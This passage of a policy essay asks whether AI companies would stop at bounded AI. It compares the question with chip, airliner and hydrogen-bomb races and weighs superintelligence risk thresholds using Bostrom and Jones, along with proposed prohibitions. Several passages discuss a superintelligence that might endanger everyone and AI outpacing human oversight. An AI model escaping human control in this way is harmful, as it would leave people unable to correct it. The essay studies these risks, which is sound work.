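| Capital spending | $0.7 billion | $41 billion |

The gap has since widened. In the third quarter of 2026, GlobalFoundries' revenue rose 13 per cent to $1.9 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *GlobalFoundries revenue rises 13% as data center demand offsets mobile decline*), while TSMC's rose 41 per cent to $46.7 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). TSMC now takes in about as much in four days as GlobalFoundries does in three months. GlobalFoundries' ordinary business was still making money, although the company reported a net loss of $270 million for the quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GlobalFoundries Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the loss largely to a $441 million accounting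 charge for shares that the company issued to the US government.

GlobalFoundries found customers who cared less about transistor size than about other features, such as built-in radio or low power use. According to its 2021 prospectus, 61 per cent of the wafers it shipped in 2020 were for products that no other company could make without a significant redesign, up from 47 per cent in 2018. Switching costs could protect a company selling bounded AI in the same way.

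In 2018, GlobalFoundries cited a forecast that chips of 7 nanometres and below would make up less than a quarter of the market for contract chipmakers in 2022. By 2025, those chips brought in 74 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue. GlobalFoundries may still have been right to stay out, because it would have entered this market with a small plant, borrowed money and few committed customers. TSMC's profits as the winner are a poor guide to what a struggling fourth competitor would have earned.

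Development of the most advanced chips didn't stop either. When GlobalFoundries dropped out, Intel, Samsung and TSMC remained, as IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reported at the time. All three were still developing such chips at the start of 2026, when TSMC was already producing 2-nanometre chips in volume.

One company's exit can make it more attractive for the others to continue. Suppose the next generation of chips will bring in $60 billion after manufacturing costs, and each company must spend $25 billion to develop it. Three equal competitors would earn $20 billion each, not enough to cover the development cost. If one leaves, the other two earn $30 billion each and make a profit. If the development cost rises to $35 billion, another company leaves and the last one collects all $60 billion. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of competitors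 long before they stop development, which ends only when the next generation costs more to develop than the whole market will pay for it.

TSMC's conduct is also direct evidence that a large income doesn't always satisfy a company. It ended 2025 with $98 billion in cash and securities, and could have slowed down and kept selling the chips it already made. Instead, it planned to raise capital spending to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, with 70 to 80 per cent going to advanced technologies. Equipment to make the same number of chips costs substantially more at 2 nanometres than at 3, and TSMC expects a later generation to cost more still. It keeps investing because its customers keep paying for better chips.

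### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The large jet airliners of the late 1950s cruised at a little over 80 per cent of the speed of sound, and so do today's. Going much faster takes a great deal of fuel, because shock waves form around an aircraft as it approaches the speed of sound and greatly increase its drag. Concorde, the British and French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, generated only about seven times as much lift as drag at that speed, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747 at its own cruising speed. Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

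Concorde also carried only about 100 people. A 747 with 400 seats flying half as fast could carry twice as many passengers across the Atlantic in the same number of flying hours. An airline could cover Concorde's higher cost per seat only by charging much more for each ticket. If a supersonic ticket saved three and a half hours and cost $3,500 more, it would be worth buying only for passengers who valued their time at more than $1,000 an hour. Such passengers exist, but there are too few to fill a worldwide fleet of supersonic airliners.

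The British and French governments paid to develop Concorde and never recovered the money. Airlines from many countries took out options to buy it, but most withdrew in the 1970s as fuel prices rose. Only the two national airlines put it into regular service, with 14 aircraft between them. British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concordes, helped by taxpayers having covered the development costs. Concorde retired in 2003, and there has been no supersonic passenger service since.

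The United States had planned a larger and faster rival to Concorde. President Kennedy announced the project in 1963, partly in response to Concorde, and the government agreed to pay for most of the development. Boeing won the contract, and airlines reserved more than 100 aircraft. Congress ended the funding in 1971 after a campaign against the aircraft's cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. Concorde was already making test flights, but Boeing didn't continue with its own money. It had little reason to try to beat Concorde to the market, because winning that market did not look profitable.

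Boeing tried again in 2001, proposing an airliner that would fly just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred to save fuel, so Boeing instead developed the 787, which is more efficient but no faster than earlier jets. An airline lost little by flying slower aircraft, because most passengers chose by price.

Noise further reduced the market for supersonic aircraft, though the cost of flying so fast was probably the larger obstacle. People on the ground hear the shock wave from a supersonic aircraft as a loud boom. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, citing surveys of public opinion about the noise. This ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But Congress had cancelled the American supersonic airliner two years before the ban, and the ban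 never applied to the Atlantic, where Concorde had no supersonic competitors and still no company built a successor.

On 30 June 2026, the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit, but the ban applies until a final rule replaces it. Meanwhile, NASA is testing an aircraft that produces only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). The American company Boom Supersonic has flown a small test jet, the XB-1, at "Mach cutoff", where the atmosphere bends the sonic boom upwards before it reaches the ground (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*). Its planned airliner, Overture, would cross from New York to London in 3 hours 40 minutes (Funk, 2026, *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America*).

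A new rule would open up more routes, but Overture would still need enough passengers willing to pay for the time saved. If it succeeds, airliner speeds will have stalled only until quieter aircraft and a change in the law made another attempt worthwhile.

### When a commercial race stops

Four conditions account for most of the difference between these cases.

| | Trading speed | Advanced chips | Airliner speed |
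|---|---|---|---|
| Does income depend on being ahead of rivals? | Almost entirely | To a large extent | Very little |
| What does the next step cost? | Little enough for a few firms to afford | More each time, beyond all but three companies | More than the market would repay |
| Will customers pay for it? | Other investors pay without choosing to | Yes, especially for phones and AI | Too few will |
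| What do the rules do? | Reward whoever is first | Place no limit on progress | Ban its use over land |
| Did the frontier stop? | No | No | Yes, for decades |

AI is closest to chips on the first condition, since some customers, such as programmers, want each better model, while others, such as people who need translations, don't. Parts of the AI market resemble trading because the customers compete with each other. If the two trading firms in the example used AI instead of cables, each would pay up to $50 million a year for a model slightly better than its rival's, even if the old model could already do everything trading required. Hackers and the companies they attack have a similar reason to want the better model. But such markets may be only a small part of the total. The $5 billion a year at stake in the trading races is less than a third of what Anthropic took in during one quarter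 of 2026.

Developing the next generation of AI models already costs enough to drive companies out of the race. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the first half of 2026, close to what GlobalFoundries' owner refused to spend on a new plant and another generation or two of chips. If these costs keep rising, more AI companies will probably stop developing frontier models. But the remaining companies would then gain customers, as they did in chips, and better algorithms or AI researchers could make the next generation cheaper to develop.

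An AI company that gives up the frontier is also likely to have a harder time than GlobalFoundries did. Old chip technology holds its value well. TSMC began offering 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and they still brought in 14 per cent of its wafer revenue in 2025. A competitor would have to spend billions of dollars on a plant to make them. By contrast, the price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly, and a competitor can download an open model in an afternoon. Probably only a company with some other protection, such as private medical data, could follow GlobalFoundries' example.

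The claim is most likely to hold if customers won't pay more for better AI. Most passengers found the speed of a 1960s jet good enough and wanted cheaper tickets more than faster flights. Employers might feel the same about AI once it does office work as well as a good employee, and AI companies would then compete on price and reliability. There is little sign of this so far, since Anthropic's revenue is still growing fast and programmers still want better models. Superintelligence might also find treatments or inventions that no amount of ordinary office work would produce, whereas Concorde took people to places they could already reach. If so, companies could not infer much about demand for superintelligence from demand for bounded AI.

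No rule yet gives AI companies a commercial reason to stop pursuing superintelligence. The ban on supersonic flight reduced what a faster aircraft could earn, and it was easy to enforce because anyone under the flight path could hear a violation. A law against selling superintelligence would reduce its commercial value, but a company could still use it privately for trading or research. Governments can also buy or subsidise what customers won't pay for, as they did with Concorde and do in weapons races.

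A rule modelled on batch auctions would instead make small leads worth less. If a government allowed companies to release new models on only two dates a year, for example, finishing a week before a rival would matter only if a release date fell within that week, and the chance of that is about one in 26. Companies would then have less reason to rush to release models, but the rule wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to start building the next one.

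## Past government races and technologies left undeveloped

The closest precedent for a company that already has powerful bounded AI is the United States government in 1949. It had bombs that could destroy a city, had to decide whether to develop one up to 1,000 times as powerful, and went ahead. But both superpowers later stopped pursuing ever bigger bombs, and people have left other valuable technologies undeveloped, mostly for reasons unrelated to already having enough.

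### The case that atomic bombs were enough

In September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The United States had 170 atomic bombs that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. These were fission bombs, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms. Several scientists and politicians wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "super", in which a fission bomb would make hydrogen atoms fuse, causing a much larger explosion.

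The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that none of its members would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, so they weren't rejecting it as impossible.

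In a majority annex, six of the eight members present wrote that nobody should ever produce a super. They warned that it might become a weapon of genocide, and argued that if the Soviet Union used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon, and they too thought the existing bombs were enough for retaliation.

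The committee recommended making more material for fission bombs, adapting the bombs for battlefield use, and adding a little fusion fuel to make them more efficient. A company that settled for bounded AI would make a similar choice, improving its existing products but not developing one far more powerful kind of AI.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked this position in a long letter to Truman. He argued that if the super could do no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was a wholly new kind of weapon, its military role had to be decisive. He calculated that a super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal 143 fission bombs, at about 7 square miles each. At that rate, the entire American stockpile could destroy about 1,200 square miles, hardly more than one large super.

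But the same figure also supports the committee. McMahon acknowledged that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, so 33 fission bombs would have been enough to destroy both if all got through. He listed other possible targets, such as fleets, armies and scattered air bases. Still, a vastly more powerful weapon can have very few targets that the old one couldn't destroy.

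### Why the rivalry argument won

The commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that the commission itself was divided. He and two other commissioners opposed the weapon. The remaining two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the super if that failed. All five accepted that, by 1956, a super programme might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by making more fission bombs. They also accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop a super about as quickly as the United States.

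The second point mattered more to the supporters. Strauss (1949), one of the two commissioners in favour, warned in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that if the United States alone renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily end up as its only owner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that this "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not prevent other countries from developing the weapon. The committee had already argued that an American programme wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from developing it either.

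The committee concluded that a super would add little to what the United States could already do. The Joint Chiefs saw military uses for it, but their main concern was what would happen if only the Soviet Union had one. An official could agree with the committee and still want the weapon because of that concern. Similarly, a company may build a model that adds little to its income to stop a rival from building it first.

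On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a more modest order to Lilienthal that day, preserved as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible.

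Truman's advisers had wondered whether even this would prejudge the larger decisions about the weapon, according to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. They were right to ask, because the scientific committee had already concluded that only an explosion could show whether a design worked, so the United States had to build a hydrogen bomb to establish that one was feasible. AI companies may face the same difficulty if the only convincing way to find out whether they can build a superintelligence is to try.

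The government also didn't know whether its hydrogen bomb program would succeed. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* still couldn't establish whether any such weapon was "feasible or economically sensible". But the government still feared coming second. A later Defense Department memo in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official collection of diplomatic documents, called it "disastrous" for the Soviet Union to acquire about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs first.

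### What each side built

The physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb by the spring of 1951. The following table shows the main tests, with dates and yields from Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) and *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The second article reconsiders the decision after the government released most of the committee's report in 1974. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released 0.015 megatons.

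| Date | Country | Test | Yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4, partly fusion | About 0.5 |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, light enough for aircraft | 15 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37, the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb | 1.6 |
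| October 1961 | Soviet Union | Tsar Bomba | 50 |

Both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, so the Joint Chiefs were probably right that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet Union. However, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* argues that the United States could safely have waited. In its worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests a hydrogen bomb in 1955. Joe 4 would have alarmed the United States into starting its own programme in 1953, with better computers than it had in 1950, and that programme would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956. A lead of a few months for either country would have mattered little, because a country needs years to turn a first test into a large arsenal. In the meantime, the United States would have had bombs like King.

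According to the article, the Soviet Union would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958. Without Mike, Soviet scientists wouldn't have known that a much better design existed and would have had no fallout to analyse. Wellerstein thinks they seem to have developed their design independently, which makes the fallout less important, but they would still have lacked the encouragement of an American success.

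All this is hindsight, and nobody can check how Soviet scientists would have behaved. If the article is right, though, the committee was correct that fission bombs were enough, and the United States built the hydrogen bomb anyway. Companies or governments could likewise be unpersuaded by a correct argument that bounded AI is enough. The benefit of restraint was also uncertain, since according to the article, waiting had a much less than even chance of leading to an agreement to limit the weapon.

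### When bigger bombs stopped being worth it

Some scientists and officers wanted to go much further. In 1954, Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, which could have started fires over an area the size of France. In 1957, the head of the US bomber force made a 60-megaton bomb his top priority. The Air Force studied weapons of up to 1,000 megatons and concluded that the largest might be feasible but was not desirable. The radioactivity might not stay inside the enemy's borders, and there might be no practical way to test such a bomb.

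More explosive power also brought diminishing returns. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the damaged area grows as

area ∝ yield^(2/3).

According to Wellerstein, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb has ten times the yield but damages only about 4.7 times the area. A bomb's weight is roughly proportional to its yield, so ten 10-megaton bombs weigh about as much as one 100-megaton bomb and damage more than twice the area. In general, dividing the same total yield among n bombs multiplies the damaged area by the cube root of n.

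Better aim had a similar effect. McMahon liked the super partly because it could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target. By the cube-root rule, a missile that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the yield. Both sides came to rely on smaller warheads that they could put in submarines or mount several to a missile, each with its own target.

The next table shows how the American stockpile changed. The total yields and the warhead counts up to 1961 are from the Department of Energy. The 1967 count is from The War Zone's *Newly Declassified Data Shows Unexplained Increase In U.S. Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*, and the 1990 count is from the fact sheet *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021) by NNSA, the agency that now maintains the warheads.

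| Year | Warheads | Total yield in megatons | Average yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 0.03 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.2 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.1 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 0.49 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 0.41 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 4,519 | 0.21 |

The average warhead yield peaked in 1957, and the total yield nearly halved in 1961 while the number of warheads rose. The most likely reason is that very large bombs had become less useful than a greater number of smaller ones. Arms control can't explain the change, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, came only in 1963. The two superpowers observed a voluntary moratorium on testing from late 1958 to 1961, but it didn't oblige them to retire any weapons.

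The treaty mattered more for the very largest bombs. Khrushchev had ordered the 50-megaton test largely to look strong, and American officials dismissed it as pointless in public but were less sure in private. In March 1963, the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, set a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 bomber could carry, which the weapons laboratories estimated at 50 to 65 megatons. Such a bomb could not be tested underground, since a 50-megaton fireball has a radius of about 3 miles. The United States therefore had to choose between the treaty and full tests of superbombs, and it chose the treaty. It could still have built a 50-megaton bomb without testing it but never did, which suggests that the military's need wasn't pressing.

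Arms control had its clearest effect later, on the number of warheads. The Soviet arsenal peaked at around 45,000 warheads in 1986 (Jacquot 2010, *Numbers*). The American arsenal fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 3,748 in September 2023 (The War Zone, *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed*). The Department of Energy attributes the large reductions of the early 1990s to treaties and unilateral commitments.

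A limit on usefulness stopped the race for bigger explosions, but only after yields had risen more than a thousandfold from the level Oppenheimer's committee considered sufficient. The rivalry continued in missiles and the number of weapons. Once a bomb can destroy a whole city, extra power is wasted. Some uses of AI, such as routine translation, may have a similar limit. A limit is harder to see for intelligence in general, because people could apply it to new problems after solving the old ones.

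### Three valuable technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but didn't. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of these cases, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*. The rough estimates below come from Korzekwa and from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

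| Technology | Value forgone | Who could have captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which cools the planet deliberately | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, for $1 billion to $10 billion a year | Mainly large countries, with benefits spread across the world |
| Nuclear power, in countries that restrict it | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives | Power companies in part, but much of the gain is better public health |
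| Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Possibly trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives during the covid-19 pandemic | Mostly the public, since vaccine makers would have gained little by selling a month or two sooner |

The last column weakens the evidence considerably, because a drug company that forgoes a trillion dollars of public benefit gives up only the share it could have captured as profit. Korzekwa regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong restraint, and he can't tell whether the real incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He expects AI companies to capture the value of their technology more easily than anyone could with geoengineering or nuclear power.

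Scientists had the most influence over geoengineering. Climate researchers long treated the subject as taboo, and together with activists they prevented even small experiments, which let opponents cite the lack of evidence that it was safe. Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, did much to break the taboo when he published a paper on geoengineering in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold.

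Public opposition to nuclear power led to regulation. Italy banned it, while safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Until around 1970, each doubling of total capacity had made plants cheaper by a constant fraction. Then costs began to rise, and with fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Rules against using a technology can therefore also slow its development. But norms vary from place to place, and France kept building plants long after Italy had stopped.

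Ethics boards held back challenge trials. A board gets the blame if it approves a trial that kills a volunteer, but not for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. It also earns nothing from a successful trial, so it has strong reasons to be cautious. Korzekwa suggests considering similar boards for AI. An AI company now usually decides for itself whether to continue, and it collects the income if it does.

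People in these three cases held back because others disapproved, because they faced legal barriers, or because the gains would have gone to someone else. None held back because they already had enough. The cases suggest that people can forgo a very valuable technology, but they don't support the idea that a company will do so because its existing products are profitable.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

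Matthijs Maas surveys many more examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

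Maas also identifies conditions that made it easier for one country or developer to hold back without an agreement. The technology would take a long time to build, the payoff was uncertain, and developers had nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. A single institution often controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. Public aversion has probably grown since then, but companies now have far more to sell before they reach superintelligence, and bounded AI gives them customers, income and experienced researchers. The claim is that this income would give companies a reason to stop, but in Maas's survey restraint was easier without it.

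Private developers are harder to stop with a single decision than a government programme is. Truman could have ended the American hydrogen bomb programme himself, because his government was both the developer and the only customer, whereas an AI company's chief executive can stop only that company. But private developers eventually need to make money, which the hydrogen bomb programme never had to do. McMahon expected the bomb to cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of what the wartime atomic bomb project cost. If governments come to see superintelligence as a weapon, they could keep paying for it after companies stop expecting a profit.

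AI progress is also easier to hide. The Atomic Energy Commission believed that it could detect the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, and a half-built nuclear power plant is easy to see, but training a new AI, as Korzekwa points out, can look much like updating a search engine. Mistakes could also do more harm. The danger from nuclear plants grows roughly in proportion to their number, whereas a single superintelligence might endanger everyone, so a rule that most developers obeyed might not be enough.

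Restraint would also come late, because AI is already a huge industry, even though nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The taboo on geoengineering restrained a small field with few careers or investments at stake. AI researchers have some influence, and many signed the 2026 petition for a slowdown. But Oppenheimer's committee included some of the most respected physicists in the country and advised against developing the hydrogen bomb before anyone had a working design. Once the government feared a rival, it rejected the advice anyway.

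These examples can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts deliberately collected cases in which people held back. Maas warns that popular memory has the opposite bias, because people are more likely to remember the weapons that countries built than the ones they didn't. It can also be hard to tell restraint from a lack of interest. Maas's survey includes Teller's 10,000-megaton bomb, but the Air Force doubted that even a bomb a tenth as powerful would be useful. A fair count would have to start with every technology that somebody once badly wanted, including those that were built, such as the hydrogen bomb.

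## What this implies for pursuing superintelligence

Companies and governments may keep pursuing superintelligence even if everyone would be better off without it. Whether they should pursue it depends on what it would add to bounded AI, how dangerous it would be, and what people would lose by waiting.

### What superintelligence would have to add

Suppose that bounded AI can provide 90 per cent of the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well, and that a disaster would leave nothing of value. If p is the chance that superintelligence causes a disaster, building it is worth (1 − p) × 100 on average, while stopping at bounded AI is worth 90. Building it therefore makes sense only if p is below 10 per cent. More generally, if bounded AI provides a share s of the value, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − s.

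Roussel and colleagues use surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. If Suleyman is right that bounded AI offers almost all the benefits, those researchers have good reason to oppose building superintelligence for now. A company could still go ahead, because its owners can lose only their investment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that rushing to build superintelligence would kill everyone, but they would consider it a great tragedy if people never built it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false choice, since people could take the time to build superintelligence properly. In the meantime, researchers could use narrow AI to develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines, and people who die could have their brains preserved in the hope that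 later medicine will revive them.

Narrow AI is the most convincing of these alternatives because it already does useful medical work, whereas nobody has revived a preserved brain. Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer. That would probably rule out the universal office worker, and with it much of the value of bounded AI. Their argument that no lives would be lost by delaying superintelligence depends on their estimate of the danger. The sick gain nothing from having it sooner if it is certain to kill everyone, but many might benefit if the risk is 10 per cent.

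### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that they would have about 1,400 years left if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it would raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded 97 per cent.

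This is the 1 − s rule again, with s equal to 40/1,400, so the calculation leaves out any life extension from bounded AI. If bounded AI raised remaining life expectancy to 700 years, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure also excludes everyone not yet born. In a forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people. His 2003 work showed that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

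Bostrom expects older people to prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they are less likely to survive until a later one. Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

### When bounded AI delivers a cure first

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people die before it arrives. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of disaster. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

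(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The table shows how a cure from bounded AI would change the best date.

| Death rate before superintelligence | Remaining life expectancy | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 40 years | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Halved by bounded AI | 80 years | 6.6 years | 10% |
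| Cut by 90 per cent by bounded AI | 400 years | 24 years | 1.7% |

In the first row, a year of waiting lowers the risk to everyone by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in that time, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. Halving the death rate halves the number who die while waiting but leaves the safety gain unchanged. Waiting is then worthwhile until a further year of safety work removes only about one percentage point of risk.

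People could decide to delay superintelligence before a cure for ageing exists, if they were confident that one was coming. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than a ten-year wait carries today.

He doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach patients. This is a fair objection, though the same trials would delay a superintelligence's cures. The effect shown in the table is also weaker in his more detailed models, where people care less about the distant future and expect superintelligence to make life better as well as longer. In those models, even if deaths had already fallen as far as superintelligence could reduce them, the best pause would usually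 be only somewhat longer.

Another assumption in these models is that safety improves fastest once researchers have an AGI to study. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would in effect be a temporary stop at bounded AI, at the point when rivals would have the most to gain by continuing.

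### Growth, lives and risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. His answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 2, even infinite wealth would make life only modestly better than it is in a rich country today, whereas with γ close to 1, large gains in consumption remain very valuable.

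In his example, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year and may also halve the death rate. The first two rows of the table are his results, and the other two come from applying the same formula to bounded AI.

| What superintelligence would add | Highest risk worth taking, γ = 2 | γ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent, up from 2 | 4.9% | 35% |
| The same growth, and half the death rate | 29% | 57% |
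| Growth of 10 per cent, up from 2, after bounded AI has halved the death rate | 4.3% | 40% |
| Growth of 10 per cent, up from 5, after bounded AI has halved the death rate | 1.5% | 25% |

If γ is 2, longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. So if bounded AI can provide the longer lives, very little risk is worth taking for the greater wealth. But if superintelligence could halve the death rate again, the acceptable risk would go back up to about 20 per cent. People for whom γ is close to 1 would accept a high risk either way.

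The more we care about future generations, the more it matters which AI provides the cures. For a superintelligence that also makes everyone infinitely rich, Jones finds that this concern can raise the acceptable risk to 91 per cent at γ = 2, because so many future people would live longer. If bounded AI had already halved the death rate, his formula would give an acceptable risk of about 0.35 per cent for the same superintelligence.

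Jones doesn't offer these numbers as a precise guide, and his model leaves out the possibility of waiting for better safety. But the numbers show that the case for superintelligence depends heavily on medical gains that bounded AI can't deliver. There are tens of thousands of biomedical researchers today, and bounded AI of ordinary professional ability might add the equivalent of millions. A superintelligence would have to find treatments that all of these researchers would miss or would find much later. Amodei's example of CRISPR suggests that such discoveries exist, but nobody knows how many there are.

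### Whether stopping needs a rule

A society that wants to stop at bounded AI will probably need rules, because the leading AI companies are still spending heavily on more capable models and rivalry gives them reasons to continue. If companies lost interest in superintelligence once bounded AI had made them rich, a law against it would do them no harm and would hardly be necessary.

With bounded AI available, society would give up less under such rules, because it would lose only what superintelligence adds. Sytsma's estimate of lost growth, for example, also includes the loss of AI workers of ordinary ability, which society would keep. Bounded AI also gives companies more money to spend on lobbying against the rules. A company that is racing only because its rivals are might not oppose them, since it would gain from a rule that stopped everyone, but the company with the best chance of winning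 has the most reason to object.

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hardin reports that the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. According to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense because it simply asked for adequate safety measures.

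If Russell is right, the prohibition would give companies a reason to invest in safety, since they could build superintelligence once they had convinced scientists and the public. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there was a consensus. Bostrom thinks a rule based on safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that governments would find it hard to write precise standards. He also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent.

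Critics mostly argue that a prohibition is unworkable. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's announced plan to invest over $53 billion toward superintelligence. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that both countries could prefer a joint moratorium if their fear of losing control were strong enough. Roussel and colleagues also cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

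Britain has proposed something more modest. On 30 November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, based on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
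- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that AI's abilities might outpace people's capacity to oversee it, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also found no reliable proof that current safety methods would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI labs were also worried and thought governments needed to intervene (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

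The four principles don't prohibit superintelligence or limit what AI can do. A company could follow them and still pursue superintelligence if it could show that people would remain in control. If nobody can show that, the first principle would have much the same effect as the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but only if governments made it binding.

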